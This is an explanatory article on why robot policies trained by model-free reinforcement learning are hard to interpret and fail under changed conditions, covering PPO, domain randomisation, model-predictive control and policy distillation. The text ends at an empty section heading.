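# Why robot policies trained by model-free reinforcement learning are hard to interpret and fail when conditions change

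## What is a model-free robot policy, and what counts as a change in its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In robotics, it produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what it observes. Today that rule is usually a neural network. Learned policies now control racing drones, walking robots and robot arms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) names ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics as companies that have built such policies into four-legged robots for work such as industrial inspection and delivery.

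The reinforcement learning methods that robot engineers use most are model-free, meaning they learn a policy from rewards without learning or using a predictive model of the environment to choose actions. Engineers therefore don't have to work out the best movements by hand, but the trained network doesn't show why it picks one action over another or under which conditions it works. A reliable policy can become unreliable when the robot carries a heavier load or the floor is wetter.

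### A puck, a box and two policies

*IV-Posterior* (López-Guevara, Burke and colleagues, 2020) introduces a small simulated task that shows all the parts. A robot arm has to get a puck into a box. It can use one policy to push the puck across the table, or another to pick it up and place it. The arm is a Fetch, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The task extends a set of simulated exercises for that arm described in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018).

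The state is the full physical situation at one moment, and the observation is the part of it that the policy receives. In Plappert and colleagues' exercises, the observation contains the position and speed of the gripper and the position, orientation and speed of the object, but not the object's mass or friction. An action is four numbers, three for the desired movement of the gripper and one for opening or closing its fingers. The policy produces a new action 25 times a second, and one attempt, called an episode, lasts 50 actions, or two seconds.

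On real robots, the observation usually leaves out more of the state, for example when the arm blocks the camera's view of the object it is handling. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. If the policy receives only observations, the process is "partially observable", and Tang and colleagues note that researchers typically model robot problems this way.

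The reward is a number that follows each action. In the puck task it is 1 if the puck is in the box at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an attempt, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return of one attempt at the puck task is 1 or 0, and its average over many attempts is the success rate. Other returns are harder to interpret. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a walking robot on a weighted sum of terms that reward following the commanded speed and penalize slips, falls and large motor torques, so two walking policies can earn the same return while behaving quite differently.

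The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the robot keeps following the policy. A state where the puck rests just in front of the box might have a value of 0.9, and a state where the puck has slid out of reach might have a value near 0. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

### How sampled returns improve a policy

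The most common training method for robots that learn in simulation is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. During training the network outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of one fixed action, so the arm tries slightly different movements in similar situations. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps and record the observations, actions and rewards.
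2. Use a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state along the way.
3. Compute an advantage for each action, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. Adjust the critic towards the returns that actually came in.
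5. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.6 when the gripper first touches the puck. If the puck ends up in the box, the simplest form of the advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the push becomes more likely. If the puck misses, the advantage is −0.6. This is an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy network.

In symbols, the direction in which to move the weights θ is the average, over the batch, of

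∇θ log πθ(a | s) · Â

where πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and Â is the estimated advantage. Nothing in this expression describes how a puck slides. The physics enters only through the rewards and states that the attempts happened to produce, and that is why the method is model-free.

A large update based on one noisy batch can ruin a policy. PPO therefore takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with that band averaged 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task.

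*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, including steps taken by older versions of the policy. Its critic learns action values by moving each estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The actor then shifts towards actions with a high Q, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Reusing old data reduces the number of attempts needed, but attempts in a simulator are quick to run. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that SAC generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, but that PPO, running many simulated copies in parallel, often reached a competitive policy in less wall-clock time.

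The two puck policies came from a related technique, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which also reuses old data. It relabels a failed attempt as if the puck's final position had been the target, so the policy can also learn from misses.

### Why training in a simulator is still model-free

The alternative to a model-free policy is planning with a model. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the dynamics, which means one can return to the same state and check what each of several actions would lead to. A planner with a model of the puck would try several pushes in the model, compare where the puck comes to rest, carry out the best push and then plan again. Some methods also learn the model. TD-MPC2, the third method in the comparison by Hamed and colleagues, learns to predict the dynamics and plans with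 those predictions while it runs.

A policy trained in a simulator can be called model-free, even though a simulator is a model, because the label refers to how the training method uses the simulator. PPO draws experience from it one step after another, much as it would from a real robot, and doesn't return to a state to compare a second action. The finished policy doesn't consult the simulator when it acts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) instead calls an algorithm model-free if it needs much less memory than a full description of the environment would take. It also treats model-free learning from a simulator as a standard case and gives it its own chapter.

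Naik and colleagues followed the usual workflow to train a walking robot. They ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 250 million steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Then they moved the network to a physical robot without further training. On the robot, the network maps 45 numbers (body rotation, the direction of gravity, joint angles and speeds, and a joystick command) to 12 target joint angles.

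If a planner uses a physics model with the wrong friction, an engineer can correct that one number and the plans will change accordingly. A model-free policy has no such number to correct, because the friction during training shaped its weights along with every other training condition.

### One policy, many environments

To talk about changed conditions, one needs a way to write them down. Let ξ stand for the environment parameters, the physical quantities that may differ between settings. In the puck task, López-Guevara and colleagues varied the puck's mass from 1 to 20 in the simulator's units, its width and height, and three kinds of friction, each from 0.1 to 1.0. Each choice of ξ gives its own decision problem, with its own rule for what happens next, so there is a whole family of problems for the same arm. The quantity of interest is

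J(π, ξ) = the expected return of policy π in the setting ξ

where the average covers the possible starting states, the policy's random choices and any chance in the physics. For the puck task, J(push, ξ) is simply how often pushing succeeds with a puck of that mass, size and friction.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "context" instead and adds the condition that it stays fixed within an episode. Strictly, this definition excludes a floor that gets wet halfway through a run, although robots do encounter such floors.

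The policy usually doesn't receive ξ as an input. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) give ξ to the critic, which is used only during training, but not to the actor, because a real robot would not have it. If two pucks look identical but one is twenty times as heavy as the other, the policy has to treat them alike at first because its observations are the same. The difference in mass shows only in how the puck moves after contact, and the policy can use that information only if it can act again.

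A policy's nominal conditions are the settings in which it was trained or normally tested. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Roboticists worry most about the shift between simulator and reality, called the reality gap. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) measures its effect as a policy's performance in simulation minus its performance in the real world, on the same scale. This difference can be written as J(π, ξ_sim) − J(π, ξ_real) only if some setting of the simulator matches reality. The simulator may have no such setting, since soft objects, for instance, are hard to simulate well with any choice of parameters.

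A common response is domain randomisation, training across many simulated settings with randomly drawn parameters. Formally, one chooses a distribution p over ξ and looks for the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over p. Naik and colleagues, for example, trained one walking policy with the friction coefficient fixed at 1.0 and another with the coefficient drawn from the range 0.6 to 1.0.

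How much this helps has to be tested by experiment, but the training objective doesn't distinguish between policies with the same average success over p. Suppose p is uniform over puck masses. One policy always succeeds with the lightest 80 per cent of pucks and never with the rest, while another succeeds 80 per cent of the time at every mass. Both average 0.8, but the difference matters to anyone who needs to move a heavy puck.

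### Four kinds of change

"The environment changed" can mean several things. In Kirk and colleagues' framework, the context can alter four parts of the decision problem. Their example of a self-driving car and the puck example both illustrate such changes.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Puck and box | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | How the next state follows from the current state and action | A heavier puck, a more slippery table | A different road surface |
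| Sensing | How the observation follows from the state | A noisy estimate of the puck's position | Different weather or light |
| Starting state | Where the episode begins | The puck starts on the other side of the table | A different location |
| Command or task | What earns reward | A new target position | A different journey |

The borders between these kinds of change are not sharp. Da and colleagues put delays between a command and the motor's response in a separate category for actions, but here the delays count as physics because they alter what follows from an action. One cause can also produce two kinds of change. When a walking robot steps onto a slope, both the load on its feet and the gravity reading in its observation change. López-Guevara and colleagues separate the starting state, s₀, from ξ, so their full description of the conditions is the pair (s₀, ξ).

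In the Fetch exercises, the target position is an extra input to the policy, as the joystick command is for the walking robot, so the policy has some means of responding to a new command. A new definition of success, such as requiring the puck to land the right way up, changes the reward. But a trained policy doesn't take the reward as an input, so it behaves as before and scores worse. Many studies leave out this kind of change. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, lets the reward depend on the context in its general definition, then holds it fixed and varies physical properties such as gravity and friction.

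### Two meanings of "interpretable"

López-Guevara and colleagues argue that a lack of interpretability can keep learned policies out of use, particularly where differences in the environment may make their behaviour unpredictable. The emphasis on differences seems right. Under nominal conditions, people can predict what a policy will do from its record, without understanding how it works. If it has put the puck in the box 990 times out of 1,000, it will probably do so again. Once the puck is three times as heavy, that record is much less informative, and a prediction needs some other basis. The arm also has to choose between its two policies, picking up and pushing. López-Guevara and colleagues say that picking up suits lighter pucks and pushing suits bigger or heavier ones, but neither network contains a label with this information.

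"Interpretability" here means knowing two things about a policy. The first is why it acts as it does, including which inputs drove an action and through what computation. The second is where it works, meaning the starting states and values of ξ for which the expected return is high. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) study both in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They treat the network as a black box and test trained policies under altered conditions to measure where they succeed. They also examine the network's internals to learn why it acts as it does, and use each kind of evidence to check the other.

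Explaining a policy's actions and identifying the conditions in which it succeeds are separate tasks. An engineer might establish that the gripper moves left because the puck's x-coordinate is below some threshold, and still not know whether the push will shift a puck of mass 18, since that depends on the table and the motors as much as on the network. Similarly, a chart of success rates might show that picking up fails above mass 12 without showing whether the fingers slip or the arm is too weak. IV-Posterior, the method that López-Guevara and colleagues propose, estimates the conditions in which a trained policy succeeds but does not examine the network's internal workings.

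## Why is a trained control policy hard to interpret?

An engineer can print every weight of a trained policy and repeat each of its multiplications, but it is hard to turn those numbers into an explanation that a person can use, such as "the arm moves left because the puck is left of the box". Some of the obstacles come from neural networks and others from the way robots work, so a simpler policy removes only some of them.

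### Working through a policy by hand

One fairly concrete test of interpretability is whether a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every step that leads to the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this property simulatability. Lipton separates the effort of working out one output from the effort of reading the whole model. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but a person answers only ten of them to reach an action. In an ordinary neural network, every weight takes part in every action, so working out one action takes about as much effort as reading the whole network.

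Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy that passes this test. It is for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest one:

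- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, and rolling right at v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. When it is rolling left there at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. A minute of arithmetic is enough to find a sensible rule, which is to push in the direction the car is already rolling.

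A person could not practically calculate a walking robot's actions by hand. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) trained controllers whose first two layers have 512 and 256 units. A network with 48 inputs, two layers of those sizes and 12 outputs has about 159,000 weights. At one multiplication every ten seconds, a person working day and night would need about 18 days to calculate a single action.

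Between these extremes, there is no agreed way to measure how interpretable a policy is. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no protocol exists for measuring simulatability. An earlier study measured the error in people's estimates of a model's output, while the 2020 study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. Instead of testing people, Kohler and colleagues used a policy's running time and its size in bytes as proxies for Lipton's two kinds of effort. Before they rewrote every policy as a plain step-by-step program, policies of the same type got nearly the same score despite having very different numbers of parameters.

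The disagreement is partly about what people want to understand. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and found no consensus on a definition. Bekkemoen's own description of explainable AI covers how a system works, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it will behave in unseen situations. The Mountain Car policy makes it very clear how the system works, but its three formulas don't show how weak the engine can get before the car can no longer leave the valley. A single score seems unlikely to cover both kinds of understanding. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

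### A planner leaves a plan to inspect

The main alternative to reinforcement learning for legged robots is model-predictive control (MPC), which is planning with a model, repeated many times a second. The controller looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … that

minimises the sum of cost(sₖ, aₖ), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) and every constraint holds.

Here f is the physics model. The robot carries out only the beginning of the sequence before it plans again.

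*Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Grandia, Jenelten and colleagues, 2022) describes such a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Twenty times a second, the controller sorts a height map of the ground into places where the robot may and may not step. The robot may step on a patch if it slopes by no more than 35 degrees and its roughness is within 2 centimetres. The controller then draws a polygon around a suitable area near each expected foothold and requires the planned foothold to lie inside it. It updates the plan for the whole body 100 times a second.

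If this robot does not step on a stone, an engineer can check whether the map marked the stone as too rough. If it stumbles, the engineer can compare the foot's planned path with its actual one, and a persistent gap between the two is evidence that the model no longer fits the conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) proposes a learned controller but acknowledges that a skilled engineer can evaluate and debug model-based controllers directly. A model-free policy for the same robot outputs 12 numbers for the present moment. Its activations may well encode something like a planned foothold, but they are not labeled to show where.

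The difference also matters when the task changes. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) points out that an MPC user can adjust costs and constraints while the robot is running. A model-free policy uses the reward only during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reduced-order Models of Legged Robots*, Chen, Bui and Posa (2023) give the example of a network trained to follow velocity commands, which must be retrained before it can follow commands for the position of a hand or a footstep.

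MPC's legibility comes with drawbacks. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) lists hand-designed gait patterns and heavy dependence on accurate estimates of the robot's position among them, and *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) adds that the physics models are usually simplified. The plan also isn't always a full explanation of what the robot does. To keep up with the robot, the solver of Grandia and colleagues takes only one improvement step per cycle, starting near a foothold picked by a rule of thumb, so sometimes the robot misses a better foothold only because the solver stopped before finding it.

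### A single action is rarely a decision

Most learned walking controllers output desired joint angles, according to *Reusing Locomotion Training Recipes Across Humanoids via Body-Aligned Virtual Joints* (2026). A simpler controller then turns each angle into a motor torque τ. This is the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which works like a spring with a damper:

τ = Kp (target − angle) − Kd · speed

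The gains Kp and Kd set the strength of the spring and the damper. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy for a robot bicycle sets new targets 50 times a second, and the PD controller on the robot runs 8,000 times a second, so it computes torques 160 times for each action.

It is natural to read a target as the place where the joint is going, but this is often wrong. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) turns the formula round to find the target that produces a given torque:

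target = angle + (τ + Kd · speed) / Kp

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) used gains of Kp = 20 and Kd = 0.5 for a small four-legged robot. With these gains, if a joint is at rest at 1.0 radian and needs 10 newton metres to hold up the body, the policy has to output a target of 1.5 radians, almost 30 degrees away from the angle where the joint should stay. With Kp = 40, the target would be 1.25 radians. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning* calls this kind of action interpretable, and it is in the sense that each number belongs to a known joint. But the number determines how hard the motor pushes, and its size means nothing without the gains.

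The PD controller's gains don't reveal how the robot will behave either. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained a policy to hold a pose while random forces disturbed the robot. The robot resisted stiffly even though its controller was soft, because the policy kept shifting the controller's targets to push back. With a different reward, the robot yielded to pushes even though its controller was stiff. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) explains that the policy and controller are hard to analyse separately because the policy is trained only on their combined effect.

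A policy spreads what people call a decision, such as stepping over a stone, over many actions. A half-second step takes 25 actions of 12 numbers each. The usual tools for explaining neural networks highlight the inputs that most affected one output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that such tools explain individual actions rather than strategies.

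How hard an action is to read depends on the robot. The puck policies command movements of the gripper, so a person can read an action as "a little to the left and down". Rush and colleagues' controllers output motor torques directly, so there is no PD controller to account for, but the 12 torques are no easier to read.

### Hundreds of mixed inputs

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs of two policies for ANYmal. One is nearly minimal and walks blind. The other also receives measurements of the terrain, and a version of it ran in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held in tunnels and caves.

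| Input | Blind policy | Policy with terrain sensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | 3 |
| Direction of gravity | 3 | 3 |
| Velocity and rotation of the body | 6 | 6 |
| Joint angles | 12 | 12 |
| Joint speeds | 12 | 12 |
| Previous joint targets | 12 | 12 |
| Height of the ground at sampled points | – | 208 |
| Earlier joint angles, speeds and targets | – | 72 |
| Phase of a built-in stepping rhythm | – | 13 |
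| Total | 48 | 341 |

Lipton's second notion of transparency is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The inputs in the left-hand column, such as joint angles, meet this requirement because any engineer understands them. But a unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of radians, metres per second and commands, and this sum corresponds to no everyday concept. The 208 height samples are hard to interpret even as inputs, since a single sample means little without its neighbours.

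Many inputs also rise and fall together as the robot walks, so several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Acero and Li fitted simpler models to imitate walking, trotting, pacing and bounding policies, then ranked the inputs by importance. For most joints, the top input was a previous joint target. It may be true that the hip target is high because it was high a fiftieth of a second earlier, but this explains very little about the policy's behaviour.

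Neither list contains the load on the robot's back or the friction of the floor, so an engineer looking for the effect of a heavier load has no single number to track.

### The gait belongs to the loop

A policy so simple that its parameters fit in one table might avoid these problems. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained roughly this kind of policy in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policies are linear, meaning each action is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no hidden layers. They shifted all the weights slightly in a random direction, ran the robot with the shifted weights and with the opposite shift, and moved the weights towards whichever earned more reward. They repeated this over many directions.

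These policies earned high rewards on all six standard walking and swimming tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, some averaged over 11,500, the highest score reported at the time. So neural networks were not necessary for these benchmarks.

The linear humanoid policies produced very different gaits. Some hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirl. Each policy was a single table of weights, but the practical way to find out which gait it produced was to run it. The weights specify only which action the policy takes in each state, while the gait also depends on the physics that determines the next state.

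In a toy example, the state s is the robot's distance from balance, and the next state is 1.2s + b·a, where a is the action and b is the strength of its effect. The policy a = −s is easy to read, but it doesn't include b, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether the robot will stay balanced. If b = 1, the next state is 0.2s and the robot quickly regains its balance. If a heavy load reduces b to 0.1, the next state is 1.1s and the robot falls over.

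The linear policies are weaker evidence about real robots. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk. The rewards are also generous, since the simulated humanoid receives 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen and can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues didn't test whether a linear policy could replace the 341-input one on rough ground.

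### Memory

Many policies carry a memory from one action to the next. At each step, a recurrent network updates a list of numbers h using the latest observation, and the action depends on both:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ, hₜ)

A recurrent policy can respond to the same observation with different actions, depending on what came before. This is useful because friction and load can't be determined from a single reading, but it also means that a record of the current inputs isn't enough to explain an action. Policies without recurrence often have a little memory too, such as the previous joint targets in the table above.

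Rush and colleagues simulated ANYmal robots whose memory consists of 256 numbers, and altered those numbers while the robots walked. Pushing the memory further in the direction it was already changing shifted the robot to a different point in its stride, and activity returned to normal within half a gait cycle. A push at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. Encouragingly, this suggests that a few combinations of the 256 numbers mostly determine how the robot walks.

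They also compared a controller trained using four steps of history with one trained using 16. The first controller's memory had seven fixed points, states in which it would stay if all sensory input stopped, and the second's had three. When told to stand still, the robot kept stepping in place with the first controller but stood with the second. A link between the number of fixed points and the stepping is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two trained networks.

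Li and colleagues found that the environment's state s and the policy's memory h settle into a joint cycle, which recovers after either one is disturbed. They therefore analyse the pair (s, h) instead of the network alone. Their policies played simple video games and solved mazes, so the result may not carry over to robots, although walking is an obvious candidate for such a cycle.

### Why the critic's forecast doesn't settle it

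Model-free training produces one forecast, the critic's estimate of future return. In the puck task, a drop in this estimate from 0.9 to 0.2 would be a sign of trouble.

But the critic learns only from states and settings that occurred in training. If every training puck was light, it may assign 0.9 to a push that can't move a heavy one. Once trained, a PPO policy also computes its actions without the critic, so the critic's estimate doesn't explain them. Some critics, such as the one Curtis and colleagues trained, can't run on a real robot because they need the true environment parameters.

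For walking robots, a low value can mean sloppy walking as well as an imminent fall, because the return isn't a probability of success. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to minimize a robot's reward by disturbing it. The adversary made the robot track its commanded speed badly and strain its motors, but didn't make it fall.

### How much of this is due to model-free learning?

If policies were hard to interpret only because they lack a model, systems that learn one should be easier to interpret. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. These systems compress each observation into a list of numbers and learn to predict how the list will change. The researchers checked whether the list predicted several steps ahead matched the one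 the system computed after those steps had happened.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with poor predictions, especially when they learned from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and propose actions, and planned with its learned dynamics alone. Performance dropped sharply on the image-based pendulum and cart-pole systems. TD-MPC2's earlier success on these systems evidently did not come from its predictions of the future, so an engineer who took those predictions as the reason for an action would have been misled. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) warns that planning can even make a learned model's errors worse, because the planner may pick the actions whose results the model overestimates.

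Model-free learning itself therefore leaves us without a plan in physical terms, or the objectives, constraints and physical parameters behind it. A controller like Grandia and colleagues' has these because engineers wrote them down. A learned model has them only if its numbers correspond to physical quantities and its predictions are accurate.

The unnamed units, the large number of weights and the learned memory come from using neural networks, whether training is model-free or model-based. Acero and Li note that walking policies usually have only two to five hidden layers, and take this as a sign that simpler models could reproduce them. A person might then be able to follow how a single action is computed.

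The feedback loop, ground contacts, many sensors and motor controllers would all remain, since they are part of the robot. They make a linear policy's gait hard to predict, and they also complicate MPC.

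## How much of a policy can interpretability methods recover?

Researchers interpret trained policies mainly by fitting a simpler model that imitates the network and reading that model instead, or by measuring how the network's inputs and internal units affect its actions. Both methods start from recorded runs, usually under normal conditions, so an explanation can fit those runs well and still be wrong once the robot carries a heavier load or someone moves the camera.

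### Why plain imitation drifts

In distillation, engineers fit a second model, the student, to imitate a trained policy, the expert. They rarely train a readable student directly by reinforcement learning, because PPO and similar methods improve a policy through many small adjustments to its weights. These methods don't suit a decision tree, whose output jumps when an input crosses a threshold.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The engineer runs the expert, records each state and the expert's action in it, and fits the student to these pairs. The student then closely matches the expert in the states the expert visited. But when the student controls the robot, its small errors take the robot to slightly different states, which are not in the student's training data. The student makes larger errors there, and these take the robot even further from the states the expert visited.

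A student policy can look perfect on the recorded data and still fail outside it, as the balancing robot from the previous section illustrates. The robot's distance from balance is s, its next distance is 1.2s + a, and the expert's action is a = −s. Suppose the expert always stays within 0.1 of balance, so all the training data come from that range. If the student is a decision tree, it outputs a constant beyond its outermost threshold, so above s = 0.1 its action is about −0.1 however far the robot leans. If a push moves the robot to s = 0.6, the expert would bring it back to 0.12 in one step. With the student in control, the next distances are 0.62, 0.64 and 0.67, and the robot eventually falls over.

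DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects data in the places where the student goes:

1. Run the expert and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Fit the student to these pairs.
3. Let the student control the robot. In each state it reaches, record the action that the expert would have taken, without carrying it out.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit the student again on everything, and return to step 3.

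If the student drifts to s = 0.3 in step 3, the dataset gains the pair (0.3, −0.3), and the next student will probably handle that state better. Kohler and colleagues compared DAgger with behaviour cloning on simple control exercises and simulated robots, and DAgger's students earned more reward.

They also tried a variant called Q-DAgger, which gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

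Each state's weight is the expert's expected return minus the return after the worst possible action. The student's errors therefore count for more when the fingers are closing on the puck and a bad action can lose it than when the gripper is still far away and a bad action lowers the return only slightly. Computing the weights requires a critic that estimates action values, which PPO experts don't have.

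DAgger leaves some gaps in the data. It treats the expert's action as correct in every state the student reaches, even states where the expert had little practice. All the states also come from the simulator as the engineer configured it, so if every simulated puck is light, the dataset contains no examples of heavy ones.

### Four gaits from ten minutes of data

Acero and Li distilled expert policies for four gaits (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding) of a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. Each expert policy was trained for about 205 hours of simulated time, but the distillation used only 10 minutes of data per gait, in 30 episodes of 20 seconds.

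Ordinary DAgger produced unstable gaits, so the expert and the student took turns choosing actions within an episode. At first the expert chose every action, later every second one, and by the end only every eighth. This gradually moved the robot from the states the expert visits to those the student visits.

They tried three kinds of student model. A gradient boosting machine adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs, and a person can plot each curve and term. Symbolic regression searches for a formula made of operations such as sums, products, powers and sines.

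Acero and Li measured how well each student matched its expert with R², the share of the variation in the expert's actions that the student reproduces:

| Student | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Formula | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Even with an R² of 0.97, a typical error is about 17 per cent of the actions' standard deviation, because the mean squared error is 3 per cent of their variance and the square root of 0.03 is about 0.17. With an R² of 0.68, a typical error is about 56 per cent.

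The boosted students walked unaided for entire test episodes, while the formulas lasted no more than a couple of gait cycles. Yet when the expert chose every second action, the pacing and bounding formulas earned 10 to 12 per cent more reward than the expert alone, so a test in which the expert shares control can fail to reveal that a student can't walk by itself. The formulas weren't especially readable either, with up to 90 terms each.

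A boosted student may control the robot well but still be an inaccurate model of its expert. The gradient boosting machine for walking earned over 10 per cent more reward than the network it imitated, so the two evidently behave differently. The explainable boosting machines also ranked the inputs differently from the gradient boosting machines, although both matched the same experts almost equally well. An importance ranking therefore reflects the student as well as the expert, and training a second student is an easy way to check it.

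Some parts of the students are readable but not very informative. In the trotting student, for example, one term for the front left hip depends on the hind right thigh. The term is close to zero unless the thigh's previous target and current angle have opposite signs, in which case it shifts the hip one way or the other. An engineer can check this rule, but it isn't obvious why a trotting robot should need it.

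How much these discrepancies matter depends on which model controls the robot. If engineers install the student, its curves or trees describe exactly how the robot computes its actions, and they still have to test how well the robot walks. If they keep the network and use the student to explain it, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

Acero and Li suggest using the explainable boosting machines to investigate malfunctions, but they tested the machines only in simulation, without changing friction or load. A robot that malfunctions on ice may well reach states missing from those ten minutes of data, where the student could produce a confident explanation of an action that the network would never take.

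### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, distilling experts into about 40,000 students. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control exercises such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots in MuJoCo and 400 for Atari video games. The students were linear rules, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose thresholds apply to weighted sums of inputs, and neural networks with at most 16 units per layer.

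The students almost always matched their experts on the classic exercises, but on average they fell short on the simulated robots and video games, even with the best distillation method. A fairly simple student could still control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs, well, but no student solved the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how much computation a good student needed. This is discouraging for the ANYmal policy, which has 341 inputs, although Acero and Li's students were larger than any of these.

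No type of student was best on every task. A small network offered the best combination of reward and simplicity in a moon-landing task, and a tree did so in Pong. The interpretability ranking also depended on whether the proxy was running time or size in bytes. Trees ran faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

There seems to be no general trade-off between a policy's readability and its performance. In Pong, the most complex students did worse than simpler ones. But Kohler and colleagues measured this by running the selected students for 100 new episodes of the same tasks. Another experiment would be needed to find out whether a simple student copes better or worse than its expert with altered gravity or weaker motors.

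Kohler and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't depend on which states a policy has visited. A verification program can prove that a small network never takes a certain action anywhere in a region of states. For the moon lander, an engineer might want a proof that the policy never pushes towards the ground below a given height. The researchers posed 500 random queries of this kind per task and found that the time for a proof grew exponentially with the network's size. Such a proof is stronger than a good fit on recorded data, but it covers only the policy's actions, and a safe landing also depends on the lander's mass and engines.

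### A separate rule for each phase of the stride

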